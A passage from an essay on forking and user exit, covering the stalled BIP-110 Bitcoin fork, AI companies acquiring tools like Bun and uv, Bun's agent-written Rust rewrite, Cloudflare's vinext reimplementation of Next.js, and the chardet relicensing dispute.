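The new chain produced two blocks and stalled. Two days later it was more than 250 blocks behind, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. The new chain had no emergency rule to make mining easier, so at two blocks a day it would have needed about 2.8 years to reach its first difficulty adjustment. Bitcoin's price stayed near $64,000 and did not visibly move in response to the split.

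About 12 per cent of the publicly reachable nodes, 3,125 out of 27,046, were stuck on the stalled chain. That share was much larger than BIP-110 ever had among miners, but it had no apparent effect on the outcome, much as Foytik and colleagues' model would predict. Nodes are cheap to run, so their number is a poor measure of how much money supports a change. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who opposed BIP-110, similarly said in a comment quoted by The Defiant that the plan could have succeeded with wide agreement among "economic actors".

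Both sides claimed to be Bitcoin. In *BIP 110*, a message to the developers' mailing list, Murch (2026) called the minority chain a "forkcoin". Luke Dashjr, who maintains Knots, later proposed documenting a new mining method for the minority chain and insisted in *Draft BIP* that the majority's blocks were the invalid ones. They were invalid under the rules on Dashjr's nodes, but exchanges and most users followed the majority chain.

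### What a split cannot copy

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Suppose an issuer has $100 million in the bank and 100 million tokens on a blockchain that splits. After the split there are 200 million tokens but still only $100 million, so the issuer can honour only one set, and the other becomes worthless. The same applies to tokens that represent shares, bonds or coins locked on another blockchain.

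This can ruin programs that depend on those tokens. A lending program may hold stablecoins as security for loans of ether. On the side the issuer rejects, the stablecoins are worth nothing, so borrowers have no reason to repay. The lenders then lose their money, even though the program's code and records are intact.

Ethereum had few such tokens in 2016. By September 2022, when it replaced miners with validators, it carried tens of billions of dollars' worth. Some miners kept a copy of the old system running as EthereumPoW, but Circle and Tether, the two largest stablecoin issuers, had announced that they would support only the new system. Within about a week, EthereumPoW's currency was worth roughly 1 per cent of ether or less. This was partly because the issuers' decision left the copy with lending and trading programs that hardly worked, and partly because most developers and users had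 wanted the change for years.

Exchange listings and names depend on outsiders too. Customers who keep coins on an exchange hold them only through the exchange's accounts, so they get the new currency only if the exchange decides to credit them. Nobody owns the name "Bitcoin" the way a company owns a product name, so in practice exchanges, wallet makers and the press decide which side keeps it.

### Do splits restrain young networks more than established ones?

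The cases only loosely fit the idea that users should find it easier to leave a young network together because it has fewer businesses, stablecoins and habits built around it.

| Dispute | Network's age | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum and the DAO, 2016 | 1 year | The reversal went ahead, and its opponents kept a small rival |
| SegWit and BIP-148, 2017 | 8 years | Miners gave way, probably sooner because of the threat |
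| Bitcoin Cash, 2017 | 8 years | A small rival |
| SegWit2x, 2017 | 8 years | The organisers cancelled the change |
| Steem and Hive, 2020 | 4 years | Much of the community left, but Sun kept Steem |
| BIP-110, 2026 | 17 years | The new chain stalled after two blocks |

Support from exchanges and large holders explains the results better than a network's age does. The youngest network produced only a small rival, and the clearest concessions came from Bitcoin when it was eight years old. Hive had the support of exchanges and most of the active community. No large miners or major exchanges backed BIP-110.

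A network's age may still matter because it changes who has to agree to new rules. As a network grows, more of its value depends on exchanges and issuers, which usually prefer the side that disrupts their business least. This makes it harder for dissenters to establish new rules by leaving, but it can also protect the existing rules from powerful groups that want to change them, as the backers of SegWit2x found.

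## Can users leave when an AI company buys the tools they share?

AI companies have been buying open-source tools to improve their coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and test programs. A tool's code and licence may stay the same when it is sold, and any change for users may come slowly afterwards. Blockchain users, by contrast, usually know in advance when a disputed rule will take effect, because its supporters name a block or a date.

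### What did Anthropic and OpenAI buy?

In December 2025 Anthropic bought Oven, the small company with no revenue that developed Bun. Like Node.js, Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and combines a program's files for release. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* lists Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of competing coding tools, among Bun's other users. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the permissive MIT licence and to continue investing in it for JavaScript developers generally.

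In May 2026, Anthropic bought Stainless, which generates the libraries that programmers use to connect their software to a company's online service. Stainless's customers could keep the libraries they already had, but they could not fork the generator because it was closed source.

OpenAI's March 2026 agreement to buy Astral covers two Python tools besides uv. Ruff finds mistakes in code and tidies its layout, and ty checks that a program uses each kind of data consistently. All three have permissive licences. OpenAI promised to support the tools, and Charlie Marsh, Astral's founder, promised to "keep building in the open, alongside our community". Both also said they would explore ways to make the tools work more smoothly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

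The deal needed regulatory approval, and it is unclear whether it has closed. In October 2026 Astral's homepage, *High-performance Python tooling*, still carried the headline "Astral to join OpenAI", though this may be an old link. The two companies remain independent until the deal closes, so OpenAI may have had little influence on how uv has changed since March.

Users kept the right to fork Bun and uv, but none of these promises gave outsiders a vote on what the developers would work on, or any other new way to influence the tools' owners.

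### Who has worked on Bun since the sale?

When Anthropic bought Bun, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, promised users that it would stay open source, that the developers would maintain it actively and in public, and that the same team would do the work. RedMonk checked these promises against the project's public records in June 2026 and found that Bun's owners had kept all but the one about the team. At least four of about seven identifiable employees from before the sale had left or stopped contributing. Another had made 745 commits before the sale and only one since.

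AI agents at times wrote more than half of Bun's commits as early as August 2025, four months before the sale. Since then their share has rarely fallen below half, and it has peaked above 80 per cent. The number of human contributors has fallen by about half, and far fewer outsiders in particular now contribute.

The sale did not start this trend. Sumner says the team had largely stopped typing code by hand before it, and outsiders had never written much of Bun. RedMonk says the employees may have left for reasons unrelated to Anthropic or AI. Still, the fall in human contributors matters for a fork, which needs people who already understand the code. An outsider who has fixed ten bugs is a plausible maintainer, and Bun now has fewer such people. The former employees might be best placed to lead a fork, if they wanted to, since they know the code and may no longer answer to its owner.

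Monthly downloads of Bun through npm, the main JavaScript package registry, rose from 445,000 to 7.3 million in less than 30 months. RedMonk warns that Bun's own popularity is hard to separate from that of programs built on it, such as Claude Code.

### How did Bun move from Zig to Rust in 11 days?

Until May 2026, Bun's developers wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program gradually uses more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun was especially prone to these mistakes because it also contains a JavaScript engine that manages its own memory automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

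Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Claude agents translated all 1,448 Zig files, which totaled 535,496 lines excluding comments. For each piece, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to about 64 agents worked at once.

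The first complete draft did not run. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on every supported system. The tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the agents could run them on the Rust version unchanged. Sumner merged the result on 14 May, 11 days after starting.

The AI work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so the team would never have attempted it.

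Outsiders had little part in the decision to make this large change to a shared tool. Sumner recalls going from "this is worth trying" to "I'm going to merge this" within days, and published the full explanation on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge.

### Were the critics of the rewrite right?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected that nobody had properly reviewed a million lines of new code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should catch them in the Rust one. Sumner would reply that the tests mainly had to confirm that the new version behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler and the reviewing agents checked for other faults. Sumner also read much of the code.

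Kelley was right that the tests were not enough. By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. One cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Nineteen is still a small number for a program of this size. Sumner counted 128 older bugs that the rewrite and later work had fixed. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745.

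Kelley also argued that some of the improvements Sumner credited to Rust were possible in Zig. The two disagree about whether Bun's team had been fuzzing the old version (feeding it large numbers of random inputs to find crashes). Sumner says the team did so around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it did no fuzzing. Neither is neutral, since Sumner works for Anthropic and Kelley's foundation lost a $60,000-a-year donation from Bun after the sale, although Kelley wrote that the foundation was relieved to see Bun go.

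Other critics doubted that the work was finished. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) pointed out that the $165,000 excluded the cost of running the tests and of all work after the merge. Lockwood guessed that the true total was approaching $800,000, assuming spending of $10,000 a day. The backlog of undecided changes from Bun's bot had also nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Tero Piirainen, a longtime user, counted more than 5,000 waiting changes from all sources by mid-August. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* also listed missed release dates, starting with 7 July.

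The stable version came out on 20 August, 100 days after the last Zig release. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 2,900 issues fixed since Bun 1.3. Bun 1.4.1 fixed another 202, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed 166 more in October and added a tool for checking TypeScript code. On 30 October, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) announced that Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks, was offering its customers Bun 1.4.4 and would retire its older Bun version.

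The rewrite therefore produced working software that other companies chose to use, despite the critics' doubts. After a few months, it is harder to judge whether people can maintain it for years without relying on Anthropic's agents. This matters little to most users while Anthropic maintains Bun, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who had to take over the project.

### What happened to the forks that kept Zig?

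Two programmers started forks of the Zig version of Bun in July 2026. *Cruller* (solenopsys, 2026) announced the first on 16 July. Solenopsys kept what a server needs to run finished JavaScript and removed the package manager, the test runner and most other development tools. The developer did not have the Oven team's resources and did not want to maintain all of Bun. Programmers who use Cruller still need Bun to write and prepare their programs.

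By late August solenopsys reported that *Cruller* was running stably in a live service. This was the developer's own deployment, so it is weak evidence of wider use. Solenopsys planned to make Cruller work with other JavaScript engines, which would take it further from Bun.

*Buz* (jazzzooo, 2026), posted on 24 July, described a more ambitious fork that would eventually replace Bun completely. To keep up, its developer, jazzzooo, copied the new tests from the Rust version. Buz failed many of them, and jazzzooo expected "a treadmill of keeping up with upstream". The project's page that month warned against using it in production because it had known security holes and an outdated JavaScript engine. Buz ran only on Linux.

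Bun's licence still lets jazzzooo copy every new fix, but the fixes are now in Rust, so someone has to write each one again in Zig. The rewrite in Rust didn't change anyone's legal rights, but it made a fork of the old version harder to maintain. Buz relies on AI for much of this work, and jazzzooo rejects any contribution in which either of two AI models finds a fault. One of the two is Anthropic's Fable, so Buz partly depends on the company whose tool it is meant to replace.

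By late August, neither fork could replace Bun for ordinary users, and neither seems to have put much pressure on Anthropic. This fits the threshold model, because the rewrite harmed few users. Most people who run JavaScript do not care which language Bun is written in, and many got a more reliable program. Zig programmers who wanted to read or reuse the code lost more, but there are far fewer of them.

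### Could anyone keep a fork of uv going?

Armin Ronacher, a Python developer who had handed a similar tool to Astral, wrote in August 2024 that uv was "very forkable and maintainable" even in the worst possible future. This is plausible as a judgement of the code. Unlike the developers of Buz, a group that forked uv could start from its latest version and keep copying later fixes as long as OpenAI and Astral published them under an open licence and in a similar form.

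OpenAI could also have forked uv for free, but it agreed to buy uv's developer, Astral, instead. It presumably wanted Astral's developers, their knowledge and some control over future versions, none of which comes with the code. Few people outside Astral know uv well. In March 2026 GitHub listed 536 contributors, but only 57 accounts had made at least five commits. Excluding bots, Claude and Astral's listed staff left about 45 people, most of whom presumably already had other jobs.

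One developer in the Python forum's discussion of OpenAI's plan saw no need to fork yet, because Astral was paying for far more development than any fork could. If the team broke up and the tools got worse, people could fork them then. Waiting is sensible for users who are happy with uv today, but by the time the tools had clearly got worse, the people best able to run a fork might have moved on to other work.

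A fork would probably need a company to pay for it, as OpenTofu and Valkey did. The strongest candidates might be companies whose own agents compete with Codex and rely on uv. They would have a reason to pay even if most users were content, which would make the threat to fork more credible. But users might then exchange one AI company's control for another's, much as OpenSearch's users exchanged Elastic for Amazon.

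Python users can also switch to other tools. Several older ones do parts of uv's job, and common standards let a project's settings work with more than one tool. The same developer used uv daily but had almost no uv-specific settings. Rival tools have also been copying uv's best ideas. For example, pip, the standard Python installer, can now ignore packages released after a chosen date. In a later post on OpenAI's purchase, another developer, who was working on standards, hoped that using uv would feel like "a choice and not a requirement". Such standards help users even if nobody ever forks uv, because each person can leave without organising a group.

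Users of uv still depend on Astral for the ready-made copies of Python that uv downloads. A project to provide similar copies from python.org, the language's official site, began in October 2025, before OpenAI's announcement. In March it was stalled while its leader waited for Astral's busy staff to contribute some of their changes to Python itself.

No prominent fork of uv appears to have emerged. Users may be satisfied with OpenAI's promises, or they may be waiting. Willison, who likes and trusts Astral's team, noted in March that OpenAI did not yet have much of a record maintaining open-source projects it had bought. OpenAI has continued to buy toolmakers, and on 4 November it announced a deal for Pierre, whose open-source libraries for browsing files and comparing changes were already part of the Codex app.

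### How can a tool change direction under the same licence?

An owner that employs most of a project's developers can change the roadmap, which is the plan for what they will do and in what order, without changing the licence. Suppose one bug slows down the owner's coding agent and another breaks an outside company's website. The owner can reasonably fix its own problem first, since it pays the developers. But if it makes the same choice every week for two years, the outside company may end up with a tool that suits it badly, even though it had little reason to object to any single decision.

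The owner might also add features that work best with its own products, or stop testing the tool on systems it doesn't use. None of this would break the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made. Sumner told users at the time of the sale that Anthropic was investing in Bun as "the infrastructure powering Claude Code" and its other coding products (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sumner also promised that Bun would remain a good general-purpose tool.

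So far, Bun offers only mild evidence of such a shift. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, 64 days before everyone else got a stable release. Anthropic could have been favouring its own product, or could equally have been testing the new version on itself first. Anyone willing to take the risk could install a test version during those weeks. Many of the later improvements also helped people who never use Claude Code, since Anthropic needs Bun to be fast and reliable, as do most of Bun's other users.

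Anthropic's interests are more likely to conflict with those of Bun's other users when they compete with Anthropic. OpenCode, another coding agent, also runs on Bun. Its developers might reasonably worry that Anthropic would be slow to fix a problem that affected only them, and they would find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate.

The threshold model helps explain why gradual change is hard to resist. When 600 users share an upkeep of 1,200, they gain by leaving once the harm to each exceeds 8. A licence change that harms each of them by 9 passes that threshold immediately. If roadmap changes instead add a harm of 1 each year, the total takes more than eight years to pass it. Users may meanwhile come to rely on features tied to the owner's closed services, which a fork cannot copy. If this reliance raises their switching cost by 0.5 a year, the threshold rises too, and the harm takes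 more than sixteen years to pass it.

Everyone also learns of a relicensing at the same time, which let HashiCorp's opponents organise around a deadline. Gradual change has no such date. Users notice it at different times, disagree about whether it is deliberate and often move to another tool one by one. Hirschman thought this kind of exit could weaken voice.

Gradual change is better for users in one respect, because they can fork the newest version at any time and keep taking the owner's later fixes, which relicensing prevents. The rewrite of Bun was unusual because it cut forks of the old code off from later fixes without a licence change. It also gave unhappy users an obvious version to fork, the last one in Zig. Buz and Cruller appeared about two months later, after seven months in which the sale itself had led to no comparable fork.

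A neutral foundation could give outsiders a say before they resorted to leaving. RedMonk notes that large companies prefer that no single vendor control important software, and Anthropic eventually gave MCP, its standard for connecting AI models to other software, to a foundation. But companies share control partly to attract outside programmers, and an owner whose AI agents write most of the code needs them less.

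Without a foundation, large users could agree in advance on which events would lead them to fund a fork. They might choose events that anyone can check, such as security fixes reaching the owner's products weeks before the public version, or a feature that stops working with a competitor's agent. Such an event would give them a clear date to act, which a gradual change does not, but some of them would need to set aside the money beforehand.

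## Do coding agents make forks easier or harder to sustain?

Coding agents can do much of the work that a fork's backers would otherwise have to pay for. The controller can use the same agents, though, and they help with some parts of running a fork far more than with others. The cost has five main parts:

| Cost | The work involved | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Copying the code and publishing it under a new name | Very little, because this was already cheap |
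| Local changes | Writing the features or fixes the leavers wanted | Much cheaper |
| Keeping up | Carrying those changes over to each new upstream version | Each conflict takes less work, but there may be more of them |
| Security | Finding and fixing holes | Cheaper for defenders, and for attackers too |
| Winning users | Getting people to find, trust and install the fork | Switching gets easier, but becoming known may not |

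People copy code far more often than they maintain it. *Freie KI-Nachbauten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that PhotoCraft, an AI-built program, had more than 10,000 forks after two weeks but only 310 contributors. Most of those forks are probably idle copies, since GitHub calls any copy of a repository a fork. One of Cornelißen's headings says, roughly translated, that forking works but keeping up doesn't.

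Agents have clearly reduced the work of routine upkeep for some projects. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a WordPress plugin that Balter started in 2011 and later almost abandoned, making only four commits in 2024. Between January and early November 2026, the plugin received 756 commits, of which Balter's agents made 478. Balter typed none of that code but read every change. The plugin is not a fork, but a fork's maintainer has many of the same chores, so one person with agents could probably maintain a modest fork. In the threshold model, however, cutting upkeep by 90 per cent lowered the limit on the controller only from 8 to 6.2.

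Agents may also make a fork unnecessary. Philip O'Toole, who created the database rqlite, used to think that anyone who wanted a new feature in that kind of database would add it to rqlite or fork it, because nobody would repeat years of work to get one feature. In *The source code was the moat. But not anymore*, he now worries that someone will use agents to build a rival from scratch. But agents are also clearing rqlite's backlog, so a rival would have to catch up with a project that is improving faster than before.

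### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js in a week

An AI reimplementation is a new program that agents write to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one. Like a fork, it gives users a way to leave the original program, but it is not strictly a fork because nobody copies the code.

The best-known example is vinext, Cloudflare's version of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Vercel develops Next.js under the MIT licence and makes its money from hosting, where it competes with Cloudflare. As Bleasel notes, Cloudflare could have forked Next.js at any time. But a fork would have started with Vercel's build tools, which Cloudflare wanted to avoid. Faulkner explains in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that other hosts had to reshape the output of those tools before they could run it, and that new versions kept breaking their methods.

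Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, spent a couple of hours planning the new program with Claude. For each task, an agent wrote the code and tests, ran the tests and tried again if they failed. Other agents reviewed the changes. The work began on 13 February 2026, took less than a week and cost about $1,100 in AI usage, not counting Faulkner's time. The new program covered 94 per cent of the Next.js 16 programming interface and had more than 2,000 tests, some taken directly from Next.js. It built one sample site up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js did.

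Cloudflare had tried this once before and failed. Faulkner thinks the second attempt worked because four conditions held at once: Next.js had thorough documentation and thousands of tests, an existing build tool called Vite already provided much of what was hard to build, and the AI models had improved. Programs without good tests or documentation should be harder to rebuild this way.

Turning the demonstration built in a week into a finished product took months. According to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*, the first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement. Cloudflare has since released version 1.0 and now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its Workers platform.

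Bleasel reports that Cloudflare's agents follow the development version of Next.js every day, so Vercel's developers still decide most of what vinext has to do next. But Cloudflare's customers can now build Next.js applications without Vercel's build tools, and Vercel would find it harder to use those tools to favour its own hosting. The team behind Vite is also joining Cloudflare, which has promised to keep Vite open source and neutral between vendors. Users who leave Vercel's tools for vinext may therefore come to depend on Cloudflare instead.

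### What the tests missed

Security researchers soon found serious flaws in vinext. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe running an AI scanner made by their company, Hacktron, on the code overnight. It reported 45 problems, and they kept 24 after checking by hand, rating 4 critical and 7 high. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced seven flaws, two of them critical and some of them also on Hacktron's list. Hacktron sells security testing and Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so both had reasons to publicise the flaws, but the flaws were real and Cloudflare fixed them.

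The worst flaws could give one visitor another visitor's session. The tests missed this because they sent only one request at a time, while a live site handles many at once. Another flaw came from omitting an unwritten rule that Next.js follows, which is to keep responses to logged-in users out of its shared cache. Its developers adopted this precaution after failures on live sites. Pedhapati and Jaiswal did not find it in the documentation or the tests, so an agent working from those had no reason to reproduce it.

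A fork of Next.js would have inherited this protection along with the code. Cloudflare freed itself from Vercel's build tools by starting from scratch, but it lost years of fixes that existed only in the Next.js code. Pedhapati and Jaiswal add that first versions written by humans are just as fragile, so the flaws may be due as much to vinext being new as to its use of AI. They also argue that finding flaws takes more AI work than writing the code, because a program can go wrong in far more ways than its tests describe. If so, agents will reduce the work of writing a replacement faster than they reduce the work of making it safe.

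### Can a rewrite escape a copyleft licence?

chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim released the first version in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder form of copyleft that lets closed programs use the library. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted a permissive licence so that it could join Python's standard library. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard as writing in 2021 that there was no real way to relicense it.

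In 2026 Blanchard used Claude to write a new version of chardet in five days and released it on 2 March under the MIT licence. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 7.0.0 was 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 and correctly identified the encoding of 96.8 per cent of 2,179 test files. Later that month, accuracy rose to 99.3 per cent on a larger set.

Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because Blanchard knew the old code well and this was not a "clean room" rewrite. In a clean room, one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team writes the new program without seeing the original code. Blanchard concedes that the process only approximated this. Claude had learned the old chardet code in training and could describe much of its design from memory, with some mistakes. Blanchard told it not to look at the old code, but its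 agents still read all of an old 567-line file, 510 lines of which Blanchard had written. They read it two days after the new detection engine was finished.

Blanchard argues that the result matters more than the process. A plagiarism checker measured an average similarity of 0.04 per cent between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, while most earlier releases were more than 80 per cent similar to the one before. The new program also passes the text through 12 steps in order, whereas the old one ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence score.

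Corbet doubts that such measurements settle whether one program derives from another. A translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low on similarity, yet most people would say it derived from the original. American courts deal with this by setting aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, then checking whether the new program copied what remains, which can include the original's structure as well as its wording.

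The lawyers who commented mostly sided with Blanchard. In a comment that Willison reposted, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that license here. He noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions of chardet in the new one. Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this is probably right. But no court had ruled on an AI rewrite of this kind by the end of October 2026.

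It is also unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in the new code. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, quotes American guidance that material "generated wholly by artificial intelligence" cannot have copyright, which leaves open how much human editing is enough. Blanchard avoided the question on 24 March by moving chardet to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions. It would still matter to someone who wanted to put an AI rewrite under copyleft, which works only if somebody owns a copyright to enforce.

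In this case, AI reimplementation gave more control to the person already in charge. The need for other copyright holders' permission had kept Blanchard from changing the licence for years. Blanchard also kept the package's name so that users would get the faster version without having to do anything. As a result, a package with more than 130 million monthly downloads changed its licence through an ordinary update. Anyone who preferred the LGPL could fork version 6.0.0, but would have to find a new name and persuade people to switch.

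chardet is small, at about 4,000 lines of Python. Rewriting Linux to escape its licence would be vastly harder, and Meeker doubts that rewriting is usually worthwhile. Someone who rewrites a program to avoid copyleft ends up with what is effectively a fork, which is almost always more expensive to maintain than complying with the licence. They also have to persuade people to trust it.

### Do machine-written changes make forks harder to maintain?

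Most forks' developers keep the old code and try to add upstream's improvements by regularly reapplying their own changes on top of the latest upstream version. If both sides have changed the same lines, someone has to resolve the conflict.

Frank Denis (2026), in *AI slop is hard to fork*, argues that coding agents make forks much harder to sustain. A fork's developers rely on upstream functions and files staying roughly where they expect them. Upstream maintainers used to rearrange a whole project only rarely, because it took a lot of work and they could see the trouble it caused others. Now a maintainer can do it with one prompt, run the tests and commit the result if they like it, and everyone with changes of their own has to repair them.

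Denis adds that the repairs make the fork worse. Its developers wrote and tested each change against code they understood. After several rounds of conflicts, they are mostly trying to get the program to compile and pass its tests again, and their repairs introduce new bugs and security holes. They can stop taking upstream's changes, keep making repairs, or ask an AI to generate a competing version. Denis dislikes the last option but thinks the incentives favour it.

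Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fork has altered 20 of upstream's 1,000 files, and upstream makes 40 commits a month that each touch 5 files. If upstream's changes fall on files at random, about 4 of those 200 file changes will hit files the fork has also altered. A single commit that touches 200 files will also hit about 4. Large commits are harder to understand and to adopt in part, but the number of collisions depends on the total number of file changes. If agents raise that total to 1,000 a month, the fork faces about 20 collisions. Its developers are no worse off than before if their own agents cut the work of resolving each one by 80 per cent.

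Denis gives no measurements, and other developers' experience is mixed. Miguel de Icaza, whose team keeps 60 to 80 improvements to the Godot game engine in its own copy, claims that "AI has made maintaining forks trivial". *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes how he sent one of these improvements to Godot as a trial and had it rejected because AI had helped to write it. His experience is good evidence that agents help the people who maintain a fork, but it is a weak test of Denis's argument. Godot restricts AI-written contributions, so agents are probably not rearranging its code every week, and de Icaza's team doesn't need to attract outside users.

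Buz is a fork that kept Bun in Zig after Anthropic's agents moved it to Rust. It is closer to the situation Denis describes, and its developer expected constant work to keep up with Bun. But a change of language is an extreme case, and Buz is one developer's project.

vinext suggests a way around the problem. It shares no code with Next.js, so Vercel can rearrange its files without causing Cloudflare any conflicts. Cloudflare's agents need to follow only what Next.js does, and Vercel can't change that very often without breaking its own customers' websites. If Denis is right about machine-written code, a reimplementation may in some cases be easier to keep up to date than an ordinary fork. But its developers would also have to find the unwritten precautions that a fork gets for free.

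### How controllers have responded

Cal.com, which makes a scheduling tool, closed its source code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gives security as the only reason. AI can now search public code for weaknesses, and Pumfleet compares making code public to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com released a smaller version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. It lacks features for teams and the major rewrites the company had already made to its own login and data systems. People who fork Cal.diy therefore start well behind the product Cal.com sells.

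Discourse, which makes forum software, disagreed with Cal.com's reasoning and stayed open. The security argument has some merit, since Hacktron's scanner found many of vinext's flaws in one night. But defenders can run the same scanners, and outsiders can report flaws they find in open code, as happened with vinext. Closing the code also made Cal.com's current product impossible to fork. Bleasel thinks AI copies most threaten companies like Cal.com, which sold itself as an open alternative to a better-known product. Pumfleet doesn't mention this threat as a motive for closing the code.

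Closing a product's source code blocks ordinary forks more effectively than it blocks reimplementation, because agents can also work from the product's documentation and visible behaviour. An employee of the database company Neon rebuilt its web console in about half a day for around $100, to argue that the real product was the service behind it.

Controllers could also hide their tests. The makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, suggested moving theirs to a private repository in February 2026, though tldraw's Steve Ruiz later said this was mostly a joke and the tests never moved. Hiding tests might work, given how much Faulkner relied on them. In October, Theo Browne's agents used the TypeScript compiler's tests in a similar way when translating it from Go to Rust. But hiding tests would also hurt honest contributors and ordinary forks, who need them to check that their changes haven't broken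 anything. Scott Logic points out that maintainers have an incentive not to improve their tests and documentation, because better ones make a project easier to clone.

MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that other projects, such as tldraw and the agent framework Flue, have stopped accepting code from outsiders, partly because so much of it is AI-generated. Flue automatically closes each outside contribution and turns it into a bug report or a discussion, and its maintainers then use their own agents to write any code they want. Vercel uses agents to manage the backlog of its AI SDK, a toolkit with more than 20 million weekly downloads. Four weeks after Vercel introduced the agents, they were writing 25 to 35 per cent of the changes it accepted.

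These maintainers have a good reason, because a bad contribution can take longer to review than to write. RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), which Red Hat sponsored, similarly argues that writing code may now take almost no effort, but getting another person to accept it still takes plenty. Users of Flue can still report problems and argue for changes, so they keep their voice.

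However, their threat to leave may weaken because, as with Bun, the controller needs outsiders less and fewer of them know the code well enough to lead a fork. But refusing contributions gives skilled users a reason to keep their own versions, as de Icaza's team does with Godot. These private copies help their owners but put little pressure on the controller unless someone publishes them and others join.

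### Forks that refuse AI-written code

Some developers have forked projects to avoid AI. Drew DeVault, who also founded Redict, announced Vim Classic in March 2026 because developers of the text editors Vim and Neovim had begun using AI. In *A eulogy for Vim* (2026), he objects mainly to AI's wider harms, including its energy use, its effects on workers and the power it gives to a few rich people. *Vim Classic is a Vim Fork*, published by It's FOSS, reports that Neovim labels AI-assisted changes and has accepted many of them, while the extent of AI use in Vim is less clear.

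DeVault limited the work by starting from an old version, Vim 8.2.0148, the last one before Vim added a large scripting feature that DeVault had no time to sort through. Most of the changes carried over from later versions fix security holes. DeVault expects maintenance to be "slow and quiet". Vim Classic doesn't try to keep up with new versions of Vim, so it avoids most of the conflicts Denis describes.

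In *Forks and Spoons*, Danny O'Brien lists several similar projects, including Human Emacs, whose backers will fork Emacs if the GNU Project doesn't adopt a strong enough policy against AI. This could be a rare chance to see whether an open threat to fork changes a controller's policy, although the GNU Project may also have its own objections to AI.

O'Brien thinks human-only forks start at a disadvantage. Developers who use AI can take anything useful from these forks, but the forks' developers have sworn not to take AI-written code in return, even though the licences allow it. The disadvantage will grow as AI use spreads. Scott Logic cites a review of 112 open-source projects in which only four banned AI contributions and 71 had already accepted changes that mentioned AI assistance. Security fixes are the hardest case, because if an AI writes upstream's fix, the fork's developers have to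 write their own while attackers can already study the vulnerability.

O'Brien expects opponents of AI to reply that these forks are worth maintaining on principle, and that projects using AI will eventually fail because of bad code and model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models are trained on other models' output. O'Brien disagrees but isn't certain, and thinks people should try both approaches.

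Human-maintained code may well prove more reliable in some projects. The Vim Classic website promises a "stable, dependable editor", according to Polak in *Drew DeVault on an AI-free version of Vim*. Emms (2026), in *LinuxLinks Policy on AI-Heavy Software Projects*, explains that the review site rarely features projects that rely heavily on AI, citing problems such as weak testing, needless complexity and features that don't work as described. The flaws in vinext and the faults that followed Bun's rewrite fit that concern. But both projects added an enormous amount of new code in a short time, while Vim Classic changes very little. If Vim Classic has fewer bugs, its slower pace may be as much the reason as its human authors. A fairer test would compare human-maintained and AI-assisted projects of similar age, size and rate of change.

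### Will agents choose a fork or the name they know?

Coding agents can make it easier to switch to a new tool. Cloudflare supplies instructions that let an agent move a Next.js project to vinext. The agent checks what will work and flags what needs a person's attention. In the threshold model, this lowers the switching cost.

Someone still has to choose the fork, and agents increasingly make such choices for users. According to Bleasel, AI tools create more than 60 per cent of new databases at Supabase, an open-source database service. That figure doesn't show which alternatives the tools considered, or whether users asked for Supabase by name.

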